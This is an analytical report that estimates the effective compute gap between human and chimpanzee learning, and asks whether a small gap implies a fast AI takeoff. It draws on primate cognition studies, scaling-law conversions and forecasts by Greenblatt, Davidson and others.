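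In a laboratory experiment that Henrich and Tennie also describe, Dean and colleagues tested whether children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys could build on earlier success in a three-stage puzzle. Solving each stage gave a better reward than the one before and access to the next. Children often taught one another, and those who were taught tended to get further. The chimpanzees and capuchins never taught, and few of them reached the last stage.

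Chimpanzees may be less inclined to copy as well as less able to, which would limit how much they learn from good examples even when they understand them. Herrmann's team notes that children tend to follow the exact method they have seen, whereas apes often prefer their own. In another experiment, chimpanzees that had found their own way to get food kept to it even when most of their group did something else, and switched only when the alternative yielded five times as much.

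The availability of culture is therefore a property of the data, but the ability to absorb it is not. The four-term sum for the gap treats its terms as independent, so it misses that the value of available culture depends on the learner's ability to absorb it. Even if chimpanzees could absorb everything and both species had unlimited data, the scaling-law formula would still put them 1.0 to 1.2 OOMs apart because of brain size alone.

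Culture may also have changed how well animals learn by themselves. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) tested a version of the cultural intelligence hypothesis in which selection for social learning also improves individual learning. Their paper, *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared zoo orangutans living in similar conditions. Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean species. With only two species, something other than sociability could explain the difference. But if the same process operated in human evolution, some of the benefit of culture is now built into the brain and would count as efficiency rather than data.

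## Working backwards from differences in ability

The methods so far count the inputs to learning, such as synapses, years and words. We could also estimate the effective compute gap from the difference in ability between humans and chimpanzees, if we knew how large that difference is and how much extra compute a learner needs to make it up.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has proposed conversion rates between effective compute and ability. He measures ability in standard deviations (SDs), which are based on how much people differ from one another. Someone 1 SD above the average in a profession does better than 84% of its members, and someone 2 SDs above does better than 98%. On an IQ test, 1 SD is 15 points. Greenblatt proposed the rates to interpret his forecast of 6 OOMs of software progress in the first year after AI systems take over AI research. He does not apply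 them to chimpanzees, which appear in his post only in a footnote about synapses.

### The rate from language models

Greenblatt's main estimate is that each OOM of effective compute adds about 1.2 SDs. Part of the evidence comes from exams that many people also take. He converted the percentile scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, into SDs. GPT-4 was ahead by 0.5 SDs on the reading and maths parts of the SAT, 1.0 on the quantitative part of the GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT, 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE and 1.9 on AP calculus. He summarises this as about 1 SD and puts the difference in effective compute at 1 to 1.5 OOMs, which gives 0.7 to 1 SD per OOM.

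He also looked at three later OpenAI models, o1-preview, o1 and o3. Each was about 1 SD better than the one before on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and on AIME, a maths competition for American school students. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt finds it plausible that o1 used about ten times as much as o1-preview.

That tenfold increase applies only to reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises on problems and learns from whether its answers were right. A reader of the post objected that earlier training should count too. If o3's practice used as much compute as its earlier training, then o1's practice used a tenth of that and o1-preview's a hundredth. Total compute would then have only doubled from o1-preview to o3, for a gain of 2 SDs, or more than 6 SDs per OOM. Greenblatt replied that these models were limited on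 contest problems by too little practice, so ignoring the earlier training makes his rate only slightly too low.

The game of Go gives a higher rate. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the 1,000th best human player to somewhat above the best. Greenblatt reads this as 1.9 SDs for a little under three times the compute, or about 4 SDs per OOM. He doesn't fully trust the figure, because comparing two moments within a run can make progress look too fast. He also thinks the rate might be closer to 1 SD per OOM if the program could not search through possible moves while playing.

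Greenblatt describes his estimate of 1.2 SDs per OOM as "maybe a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars". Each OOM is also supposed to bring three times as many copies of the system and 1.25 times the speed. If developers put everything into ability instead, he would expect perhaps 1.3 or 1.4 SDs per OOM.

These models are all old by the field's standards, and the exams can't easily be reused on newer ones because GPT-4 already scored near the maximum on at least one. Two later pieces of evidence fall on either side of 1.2 SDs per OOM. Another reader compared models released between 2023 and 2025 with human experts on a virology test and found a gain of about 0.9 SDs per year. Greenblatt estimates that effective compute grows by 1.2 OOMs per year, so the virology rate is about 0.75 SDs per OOM. These are SDs among experts, who probably vary less than the general public, so the rate could be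 even lower in SDs of the general public.

The other piece is a forum post whose title gives its finding, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, where task length is how long a task takes a person. Someone in the discussion of Greenblatt's post made what they called a wild guess that doubling the length of the tasks a model can do corresponds to a gain of about 0.7 SDs. A fivefold increase is 2.3 doublings, so each OOM of training compute would add about 1.6 SDs. Neither calculation is good enough to replace the 1.2 figure, but they give no reason to think it is far off for newer models.

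### The rate from brain size and IQ

People with larger brains score slightly higher on IQ tests. Greenblatt takes the correlation to be about 0.3, meaning that a brain 1 SD larger than average goes with an IQ about 0.3 SDs higher. One SD of brain size is about 12% of volume. A tenfold increase is 12% compounded about 20 times, so if training compute is proportional to brain size:

20 SDs of brain size × 0.3 = 6 SDs of IQ per OOM

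Other assumptions lower the result. In a compute-optimal run, ten times the compute makes the network only about three times as large, so an OOM of compute corresponds to half an OOM of brain size and the rate falls to 3 SDs per OOM. The rate also falls if the number of synapses grows faster than brain volume. Greenblatt gives 3 SDs per OOM if synapses grow with the square of brain size, and 5 for a case halfway between that and proportional growth, though his inputs for the halfway case imply about 4. He mentions chimpanzees only here, saying that they seem to have fewer synapses per neuron, which he takes as some evidence that larger brains are more densely connected. The results from Sherwood and colleagues are evidence against this, since they imply that synapses grow roughly in proportion to volume.

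The correlation is probably lower than 0.3. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24. When they tried many different ways of selecting and combining the studies, most reasonable choices gave values in the mid-0.20s, and the most extreme gave 0.10 and 0.37. Estimates have shrunk since an early brain-scan study found 0.51, and Pietschnig and colleagues think selective reporting still inflates the average somewhat.

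Measurement error in poor IQ tests, by contrast, makes the correlation look smaller than it is. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* cites a reanalysis of healthy adults that found a correlation of 0.31, and up to 0.39 in studies with better tests. The reanalysis covered only 1,758 people.

The next table is this report's own calculation. It repeats Greenblatt's arithmetic with the range from Pietschnig and colleagues.

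| Correlation between brain size and IQ | SDs per OOM if compute is proportional to brain size | SDs per OOM if data grows along with the brain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (lowest) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.24 (main estimate) | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 0.30 (Greenblatt) | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| 0.37 (highest) | 7.5 | 3.8 |

All of these rates assume that the extra brain tissue causes the extra IQ. Greenblatt points out that ageing shrinks the brain and also lowers IQ in other ways, and that people with fewer harmful mutations may have both larger and better-working brains. Differences between families, such as in childhood nutrition, could also affect both brain size and IQ. On the other hand, a person with a larger brain doesn't get a longer childhood to learn in, whereas an AI developer can increase size and data together and should gain more. Greenblatt gives the brain comparison little weight, though it is one reason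 his main estimate is above 1. He expects AI progress to move closer to the brain's rate once systems are well beyond human ability.

### Applying the rates to chimpanzees

Suppose the average human is 10 SDs above the average chimpanzee, an arbitrary number chosen only to be far outside normal human variation. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, this difference requires a gap of about 8 OOMs. At Greenblatt's brain-based rates of 2 to 6 SDs per OOM, it requires 1.7 to 5 OOMs. The table shows this report's calculations in both directions.

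| SDs per OOM | A gap of 1 OOM gives | A gap of 2 OOMs gives | 10 SDs requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (language models) | 1.2 SDs | 2.4 SDs | 8.3 OOMs |
| 2 (brain size, low) | 2 SDs | 4 SDs | 5 OOMs |
| 4.9 (brain size, correlation of 0.24) | 4.9 SDs | 9.8 SDs | 2.0 OOMs |
| 6 (brain size, high) | 6 SDs | 12 SDs | 1.7 OOMs |

The first row can't be right. A gap of 1 OOM would put the average chimpanzee 1.2 SDs below the average human, at an IQ of 82. About one person in nine scores lower than that. People with an IQ of 82 can hold a conversation and read, neither of which any chimpanzee has learned to do. So either the rate of 1.2 SDs per OOM is wrong for this purpose, the gap is much larger than 1 OOM, or human SDs are the wrong unit for another species.

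Assuming a larger gap is the least promising way to resolve the discrepancy. A gap of eight OOMs below Cannell's human total would put chimpanzees at 1e17, his figure for a honey bee. Even crediting humans with a hundred billion lifetimes of data raised the scaling-law total to only 2.6 to 5.5 OOMs, or 3 to 7 SDs at 1.2 SDs per OOM.

Greenblatt's rate is easier to give up, because he estimated it from language models already within the human range on the tests in question, and his data don't show that the same rate applies down to chimpanzees. The rate from brain size is at least based on brains. With a correlation of 0.24 and compute proportional to brain size, a one-OOM gap puts the average chimpanzee 4.9 SDs below the average human. We would expect only about one person in two million to be that low.

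But this second rate comes from people who nearly all grew up with language and had human childhoods of about the same length. It measures how much extra brain tissue helps such people, and brain tissue accounts for only about half of the one-OOM gap. A brain a third the size of a human's is about 10 SDs below the human average, so applying the rate to brain size alone predicts a deficit of 10 × 0.24 = 2.4 SDs of IQ. A chimpanzee-sized brain with a human upbringing would then have an IQ of about 64, which is strangely high, since some people score lower. The extrapolation is extreme because two people 3 SDs apart in brain size differ by only about 40%. The relationship may be much steeper at smaller sizes, as it would be if ability jumps once the number of neurons passes a threshold, which Herculano-Houzel suggests might happen.

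Human SDs are also a problem because they measure how much people differ, not how much ability they have. Suppose adults know 30,000 words on average, with an SD of 10,000. A chimpanzee with 200 signs is about 3 SDs below average, and so is an animal that knows no words. Suppose also that adults average 98% on a test of following simple spoken requests, with an SD of 2 points. An ape that gets half of them right is 24 SDs below average. These numbers are invented, but they show how two language tests could place the same animal 3 or 24 SDs below the human average.

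Ten SDs is also far beyond what testing people could establish. If IQ followed a normal distribution that far out, we would expect about one such person in 1e23, which is roughly a trillion times the number of people who have ever lived. Greenblatt thinks that human variation ends at around 7 to 9 SDs above the median, and treats larger numbers as extrapolations of whatever causes the variation. Extrapolating this way makes some sense for an AI system that improves along one path, but less for a chimpanzee, whose abilities may differ from ours in kind as well as in amount.

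### Ayumu and the numerals

On some tests, chimpanzees don't seem to be behind humans. Children and chimpanzees tied on physical tasks in Herrmann's study. The best-known result of this type is about memory for numerals, and it is the basis for Henrich's claim that trained chimpanzees often outperform people on such tests.

In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Inoue and Matsuzawa taught three chimpanzee mothers and their three young at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. Training began when the young were four. About a year later, the researchers made the task harder by covering the remaining numerals with white squares as soon as the animal touched the first, so it had to remember where each one had been.

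They then compared two of the chimpanzees with nine university students on a timed version. Five numerals appeared for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before squares covered them. The shortest time is about as long as one eye movement, so nobody could look around the screen. Guessing would succeed once in 120 tries. Ayumu, the best of the young chimpanzees, did about equally well at all three durations. The students got worse as the time got shorter, and so did Ayumu's mother, Ai, who scored below the human average. Science News Explores' *Primate memory showdown* reports that Ayumu and the students both got about 80% right at 650 milliseconds, but at 210 milliseconds he still got nearly 80% and they got about 40%.

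Ayumu had practised with covered numerals for a long time before the timed test, while the students had not practised at all. The test also gave each chimpanzee 500 trials and each student only 50. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) gave two people practice on the same task, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy of about 79%. In *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, Collins describes a later study by Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson in which two students did better than Ayumu after training. Collins had written in a 2012 post that the chimpanzees won, but he now thinks the claim that they have superior memory doesn't hold up.

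Two people are a small sample, but they are enough to show that adults can reach Ayumu's level. In *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan put a version of the task online to look for more such people, and found that people could do better than the 2007 results suggest. They overstate the original experiment, describing chimpanzees remembering nine numerals after 210 milliseconds when the published timed test used five.

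The difference between Ayumu and people, measured in human SDs, therefore changes sign when the people practice. He scores above the average of untrained students, level with the two people Silberberg and Kearns trained, and below the two Cook and Wilson trained. Practice is a kind of training compute, so the original experiment compared a chimpanzee who had trained on the task for a long time with nine people who had barely started. Ayumu was also the best of the young chimpanzees, so his scores are a poor guide to the average chimpanzee's ability.

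Humans do better than chimpanzees on other tests of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, but by very different amounts. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, conclude that chimpanzees can hold 2 ± 1 items and adult humans 7 ± 2, which makes chimpanzees similar to children of four or five. The difference of five items should not be read as 2.5 SDs, because Read and colleagues describe the ± 2 as a range of likely values, not an SD. If the range covered 95% of adults, one SD would be about one item and chimpanzees would be about 5 SDs behind.

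Chimpanzees did better in an experiment that needed less training. Thirteen of them searched for food in a set of containers and had to remember which ones they had already tried, with 15 seconds between choices. Some remembered at least their last four choices, which is above the range that Read and colleagues give. In SEED Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory*, one of the researchers compares their performance to that of seven-year-old children.

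Scores on a memory test also depend on more than memory. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* reports that chimpanzees did worse with more numerals, even when the numerals stayed visible. Part of the difficulty was putting two-digit numerals in order, which adult humans have done since childhood.

### Brain size and ability across primates

Averaging over many tests might give a steadier measure than any single test. Robert Deaner and three colleagues tried this for primates in 2007. Some of them had already found that certain species do better than others across many kinds of task, as if species differed in general intelligence. According to Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!*, the four then checked how well eight measures of brain size predicted that general ability. The absolute sizes of the brain and the neocortex were good predictors, but the measures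 that corrected for body size were not.

This supports using absolute brain size in Cannell's formula. It shows that larger-brained species tend to do better, but not how many human SDs a threefold difference in brain size corresponds to. Deaner also warned against ignoring body size completely, because some brain tissue probably just handles the extra signals of a larger body, and without any correction elephants and whales ought to be smarter than people. He thought the team had data on too few species to settle the matter.

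The later paper *A farewell to EQ* estimates that brain size rises with body mass to the power of about 0.27 for reasons unrelated to cognition. If a human weighs 1.5 times as much as a chimpanzee, body mass explains a factor of 1.1 of the threefold difference in brain size, leaving a factor of 2.7. This correction is less than 0.05 OOMs, so body size hardly matters when comparing these two species.

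*Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* (2024) supports Deaner's finding about absolute brain size with a larger dataset, from a memory test given to 41 species. Total brain size predicted performance, and the relationship became tighter as the researchers removed the species with the fewest animals tested. Brain size relative to body size did not predict performance, and the size of the regions thought to handle short-term memory predicted it no better than total brain size did.

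Primates with larger brains don't always do better on broad test batteries. Lemurs did nearly as well as monkeys and apes on the same kinds of physical and social tests, despite having much smaller brains. Either brain size matters less than Deaner's result suggests, or these tests are too coarse to separate the species, as the similar scores of ravens and apes also suggested.

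## The argument that a small gap had a large effect

A small effective compute gap is the starting point of an argument for fast takeoff, the idea that AI could go from modest abilities to far beyond human ones within a few years or less. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Humans learn with only a small multiple of a chimpanzee's effective compute, perhaps 10 to 100 times as much.
2. Humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees.
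3. So a small increase in effective compute has made a vast difference to ability at least once.
4. AI systems gain ability from compute in roughly the way that brains do.
5. So a small increase in AI's effective compute could also make a vast difference, and developers could achieve it quickly.

The estimates from brain size, learning time and scaling laws support the claim that human learning uses a small multiple of the effective compute of chimpanzee learning, as long as they leave out the experience that humans inherit through culture. The difference in ability looks vast if we compare what the two species have built, but smaller in tests of individuals, such as the physical tasks on which two-year-old children tied with chimpanzees.

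No single person built a spacecraft, which is a problem for the argument. If we measure ability by what humanity has achieved, the compute should include the learning of everyone who contributed, and the human multiple over chimpanzees is no longer small. If we count only one person's upbringing, we should judge ability by what that person could do without inherited knowledge, which might not be very impressive.

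### Yudkowsky on better algorithms

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, puts the human brain at about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, instead of the usual three, but doesn't think the difference in size between the species explains much. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so he would expect humans to have evolved much faster if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, had been enough. He concludes that most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees are "almost certainly algorithmic", meaning they lie in how the brain processes information.

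Yudkowsky's argument is therefore mainly about the returns on better software. Over about five million years, our ancestors' algorithms improved while their brains grew roughly fourfold, and their brains did not need to grow a hundredfold. Later improvements also don't seem to have been much harder than earlier ones, since getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky admits that this comparison is very simplified, but he uses it to argue against the view that each further gain in intelligence requires exponentially more computing power. If that view is wrong, an AI system might keep improving its own algorithms without waiting for new chip factories.

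Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection should have favored smaller brains that used less energy. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so he infers that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable.

This version is hard to reconcile with a small gap in *effective* compute. The factor of four covers only hardware, and Yudkowsky gives no figure for the improvement in algorithms. If human algorithms were a thousand times as efficient as a chimpanzee's, the gap would be 3.6 OOMs, and the argument would only show that a large gap had a large effect. If the total gap is two OOMs, the fourfold difference in brain size leaves a factor of at most 25 for longer learning and better algorithms together. The evidence from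 cell counts and human-specific genes suggests that the algorithmic factor is small, but nobody has measured it.

### Shulman on primate evolution

Carl Shulman puts more weight on quantity. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he says that humans have brains more than three times as large as chimpanzees' and a longer childhood, and compares this to training a bigger AI model for longer. Larger training runs have repeatedly given AI systems new abilities, including some that sceptics had considered out of reach, so he thinks scaling up a primate brain could plausibly have done the same. He does not give a total for the gap.

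Shulman argues that other animals did not follow the same path because too few would survive a long childhood. If an animal has a 50% chance of dying every three months, only about one in a thousand will live to 30 months, so a large brain that takes that long to train would almost never benefit the animal. Our ancestors were large, long-lived animals with a lower risk of early death. Language and technology then let them learn more from each year of childhood, while hunting and fire helped to supply the energy for a larger brain. AI developers don't face the same penalty for training longer, because their costs rise roughly in proportion to the length of the run.

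In the same interview, Shulman estimates that doubling the size of a human brain would add only about 2 standard deviations of cognitive ability, while raising the brain's share of the body's energy use from 20% to 40%. That gain is much smaller than the difference between a chimpanzee and a person, so brain size alone is unlikely to explain it. He attributes much of the human advantage to brains and culture each making the other more valuable, which a ratio of compute doesn't capture.

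### The gap in years of AI progress

The gap sounds small to AI researchers because effective compute in their field grows by the same amount so quickly. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on forecasting AI progress, estimates that effective compute for the largest training runs grew by about 1 OOM per year over the previous decade. About 0.5 OOMs per year came from higher spending, 0.1 from cheaper computing and 0.4 from better algorithms. Greenblatt's more recent estimate is 1.2 OOMs per year.

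Forethought counts a GPT-sized jump, roughly the distance between one numbered GPT model and the next, as three OOMs. The table uses these rates to convert several estimates of the gap, and the conversions are this report's own calculations.

| Estimate of the gap | OOMs | Years at 1 OOM per year | Years at 1.2 OOMs per year | GPT-sized jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and learning time, low | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
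| Cannell's tenfold estimate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Size and learning time, high | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Top of the range in the 2025 dispute | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Scaling law with full credit for culture, 2024 coefficients | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.9 |

A gap of one to two OOMs is therefore about one or two years of AI progress, and less than one GPT-sized jump. But most of that progress has come from developers buying more computing power. In a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips is fixed, so only the 0.4 OOMs per year from better algorithms would continue. At that rate, one to two OOMs would take 2.5 to 5 years, unless AI systems sped up the research.

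### Several such spans without a comparable break

AI has already gone through several compute increases of one to two OOMs. Between AlexNet in 2012 and Google's PaLM in 2022, raw compute grew by 6.7 OOMs, enough for three to six such increases, even before counting algorithmic improvements. AI systems gained many abilities in that period, but it is hard to point to one increase that produced a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human.

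Results from later models also suggest fairly steady progress. Between 2023 and 2025, scores on the virology test and in the programming and maths contests rose quickly, but in several steps rather than one leap. These results cover only a few skills and releases, so they can't rule out a sudden change elsewhere.

Individual skills can improve very quickly. AlphaGo Zero needed less than half an order of magnitude of extra compute to climb past the best human Go players. If every skill had improved that much at the same time, the result might have looked like the difference between apes and humans.

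In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of a 2023 forecasting report suggests why this might not happen. Primate brains are all built in much the same way, so a growing primate brain might overtake humans at nearly everything within only about a doubling in size. AI systems are built differently from brains, so they are likely to become useful in many areas before they overtake people in all of them. The reviewer doesn't consider this conclusive, because an AI system far ahead in enough areas could use those strengths to make up for its weaknesses.

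The record of AI progress is also weaker evidence against a sudden leap than it appears. Cannell's table spans 14 OOMs from roundworm to human, and a chimpanzee would be about one OOM below the top. Someone who had watched brains grow through the first 13 OOMs would have seen no civilisation, and might have wrongly concluded that one more would make little difference. If, for example, a single great leap were equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of 14 OOMs, there would be a 50% chance of crossing the first seven without seeing it. Several OOMs without a leap should make us expect one less, but they don't rule one out.

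### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that chimpanzees are bad at science and engineering because evolution did not select for those abilities. It favoured animals that left more offspring, and an individual gains little from passing on knowledge that mostly helps others. When culture began to matter for survival, selection for the relevant abilities became stronger and progress looked sudden. But AI developers have been trying to make useful systems all along, so Christiano expects AI at the equivalent of the chimpanzee stage to have a good fraction of the economic value of a human-level system. He finds it conceivable that a system only as smart as a crow, but designed for science, could outdo humans at it.

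In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo calls this the "changing selection pressures argument". He divides it into the claims that animals could easily have evolved culture if evolution had selected for it, and that AI developers won't overlook similarly easy improvements. He gave them probabilities of 50% and 30%. If they are independent, there is a 15% chance that both are true, and one reader said that Ngo should therefore be about 85% confident that Christiano is wrong. Ngo, who had moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, replied that he was less sure this deep into a debate that they were arguing about the right thing.

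One of Ngo's doubts is that culture may be of little use until a species can copy skills accurately enough. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about ten learners on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95%, it passes through about twenty. A small improvement in copying could therefore make culture much more valuable, and progress might be abrupt even if evolution had favoured culture from the start. A reader objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others. Fishing might spread long before house-building, so the number of shared skills could still grow gradually.

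Ngo also doubts that developers will find every easy improvement. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert criticised an early version of them in the book *Perceptrons*. If computing power keeps growing while everyone overlooks an important idea, the idea could have a much larger effect when someone tries it. Another participant in the discussion replied that Christiano's argument doesn't require clever developers. Even clumsy developers test whether their systems are useful, whereas evolution did not select animals for their ability to build a civilisation.

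Another rejoinder is a thought experiment in which evolution selects for speed. It would have produced cheetahs and falcons, and then perhaps humans, who are slow runners but can build cars and rockets. Selecting for speed would not have made progress in speed smooth, because the greatest gain would have come from an ability that seemed irrelevant. This shows that Christiano's argument can fail in principle. But the example is invented, so it provides little evidence about how likely such a surprise is in AI.

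### A one-time gain from culture

If humans owe their success mainly to culture, as the cultural intelligence hypothesis holds, the growth in brain compute may have had a large effect only because it helped start cultural accumulation. Quintin Pope develops this objection in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, where a "sharp left turn" means a sudden jump in abilities. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies and only genetic changes carry over, but culture let humans pass on some of what they learned.

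Pope uses a rough calculation to illustrate how much this could matter. If a brain changes twice per second over a 20-year generation, it makes about 1.2 billion small updates, whereas evolution makes one update per generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn is passed on, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. Pope assumes that an update in the brain is worth at least as much as one by evolution, and thinks this is conservative.

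He sees no similar store of wasted learning in AI. Developers already put most of their compute into training one large model, and language models learn from human text from the start. Developers train each new model from scratch, but with far more compute than the last. If every model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the newest. Recovering all they had learned would help much less than culture helped humans.

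Yudkowsky considered a similar objection in 2013. He accepted that people reached the Moon partly because there are many of them and they can share knowledge, so the achievement overstates how much better a single human brain is. But he doubted that chimpanzees would ever understand linear algebra, even if they could transfer skills directly from one brain to another. Apes raised by people learn more than other apes but much less than children. This partly supports his view, since culture could have been essential to human achievements without being enough to produce them.

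Yudkowsky also questions whether humans have already gained most of the benefit of sharing knowledge. People pass on skills slowly and incompletely, whereas AI systems could copy themselves and might transfer whole skills. He also considers whether most of the gain comes from starting to accumulate a little knowledge, with relatively little added by perfecting the process. The printing press is evidence against this, because it came long after speech and writing and still seems to have had very large effects. Yudkowsky is willing to believe that our ancestors crossed important thresholds, but is very sceptical that no others remain.

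AI systems learn from human text what people have already discovered, but the text doesn't give them a way to accumulate their own discoveries, so a new gain of that kind is still possible. Pope thinks something similar could happen if AI systems bring about a fast takeoff by contributing to AI research or gathering new data for their own training, though he expects a smaller relative jump than culture produced. Researchers can study both processes in current AI systems, so in his view comparisons with chimpanzees add nothing to the forecast.

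### Davidson's estimate for AI

Forecasters can also estimate the compute gap between useful and fully capable AI without comparing humans to apes. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) gives a best guess that training AI that could readily perform all cognitive tasks takes about 4 OOMs more effective compute than training AI that could readily perform only 20% of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. He considers anything from about 1 to 8 OOMs plausible. Some summaries give a range of 1 to 9, but 9 is an upper bound in his report, based on guesses that 1e36 FLOP would be enough for all tasks with 2020 algorithms and that 1e27 would not be enough for 20%.

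Most of the evidence comes from AI. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, an increase of 2.5 OOMs. Davidson guesses that getting AI from doing 20% of tasks to doing all of them might take two more improvements of that size, or about 5 OOMs. The increase needed could be even larger if some tasks require training on problems that take months instead of seconds. It could be smaller if it is hard to automate only part of a job, because AI might then have to be nearly good enough for the whole job before companies could use it for any of it.

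The main biological evidence is the relation between brain size and IQ in people. Davidson assumes that a 10% larger brain adds about 5 IQ points. Making a brain ten times larger takes about 24 such increases, which would add 120 points at the same rate. He thinks this would be enough to cross the gap. The larger brain corresponds to 1 OOM more lifetime compute, or 2 OOMs if training data must grow along with the model. He says that comparisons between chimpanzees and humans support similar arguments, but his summary gives no separate figure for them. They also contribute to his view that a gap much larger than 5 OOMs is unlikely.

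The reviewer quoted earlier calls the animal evidence "very ungrounded", because it depends on guessing whether a brain like a chimpanzee's or a mouse's could do economically useful work. The reviewer accepts this evidence as a loose lower limit, but objects to averaging it with other estimates. AI is much better at some tasks than others, so covering the whole economy should take more compute than making a brain-like learner somewhat smarter.

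The reviewer finds some support for the assumption that larger brains learn from more data. Great apes start to search for hidden objects at about five months and humans at about eight, a ratio of 1.6. The human cortex has 1.8 to 2.2 times as many neurons by the same figures. Multiplying the two ratios gives a compute ratio of about 3 to 3.5, close to the lowest estimate from size and learning time. However, a single milestone in infancy is weak evidence about learning over a whole childhood.

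The forecast depends strongly on the size of the gap. The table shows three scenarios from the slides, which present the same framework, and this report's own calculation for a gap as small as the one between chimpanzees and humans.

| Scenario | Compute gap (OOMs) | Growth (OOMs per year) | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.5 | 1.3 | about 3 years |
| Aggressive | 1 | 2 | about 6 months |
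| Conservative | 8 | 0.5 | about 16 years |
| Chimpanzee–human gap at the median growth rate | 1 to 2 | 1.3 | 9 to 18 months |

The two gaps have different starting points, so the last row is not a forecast. A chimpanzee can't do anything close to 20% of the cognitive work in a modern economy, so if AI developed like a primate brain, going from 20% of tasks to all of them should take less compute than going from chimpanzee to human. Davidson's estimate is larger because he expects AI to become useful at some tasks long before it can do the rest.

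## The 2025 dispute over how far software can improve beyond human learning

The estimate of one to two OOMs comes from an online argument about AI in which chimpanzees were a side issue. The main question was where the effective limits of software lie, meaning the point at which better software can no longer get more ability from the same compute. If those limits are only slightly above human learning, a software intelligence explosion would stop soon after AI systems learned as efficiently as people. One participant argued that young humans learn much as young chimpanzees do, so evolution has probably left little to improve. Another replied by estimating the gap between the two at one to two OOMs.

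### Three estimates of the distance

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimated that AI systems working on AI software could raise effective compute by about 13 OOMs, or about four GPT-sized jumps, before reaching physical limits. In the forum discussion that followed, one of the three split the figure into 5 OOMs to match the efficiency of human learning and 8 more beyond it.

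Forethought's note on physical limits, published the same month, gives about 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs), the midpoint of a range from 9 to 15. It assumes that OpenAI will train GPT-6 with 1e29 FLOP, and that each operation will be as useful as one in a human brain. A human upbringing takes 1e24 FLOP, so the AI would be 5 OOMs less efficient than a human at learning. The note then adds 4 to 10 OOMs for improvements on human learning.

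Davidson and Houlden start from ASARA, AI that can fully automate AI research. They define it as AI that could replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. If training ASARA takes 1e28 FLOP, it is 4 OOMs less efficient than a human learner. They widen this to between 2 and 6 OOMs, add the same 4 to 10 OOMs, and get a total of 6 to 16 OOMs.

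The three figures are not independent, because they rest on effectively one set of guesses about the distance between human learning and the limit. Davidson worked on both papers, and the note takes its 4 to 10 OOMs from his work with Houlden. The difference between 5 OOMs and 4 comes only from different guesses about how much compute the AI's training will take. A more wasteful training run leaves more room for improvement but doesn't change the limit.

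### Where the gains would come from

Davidson and Houlden list seven ways to improve on human learning. The table gives their ranges, with the conversions to OOMs rounded.

| Source of gain | Factor | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| More data for a brain of this size | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 |
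| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination than language allows | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| **Total** | | **4 to 14** |

The relevance range reflects how little of an expert's life goes into learning the job. Someone who becomes an AI researcher spends at most eight hours a day on focused, relevant study, and probably much less. The physical constraints include signals that travel slowly across the brain and synapses that change only in response to nearby activity. A brain also can't use the same learned connection strengths in several places at once, the way a transformer can.

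The total originally read 4 to 12, but a reader added up the upper ends again and got 14. The reader was probably Lukas Finnveden, whom Davidson credits elsewhere in the discussion with arguing for a wider range. Davidson corrected the text but kept 10 as the upper end in the model. The top of the range seemed extremely high to him and Houlden, and they suspected that some of the gains overlapped. The reader did not find 14 so extreme, since the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005, though he admitted this example was somewhat cherry-picked.

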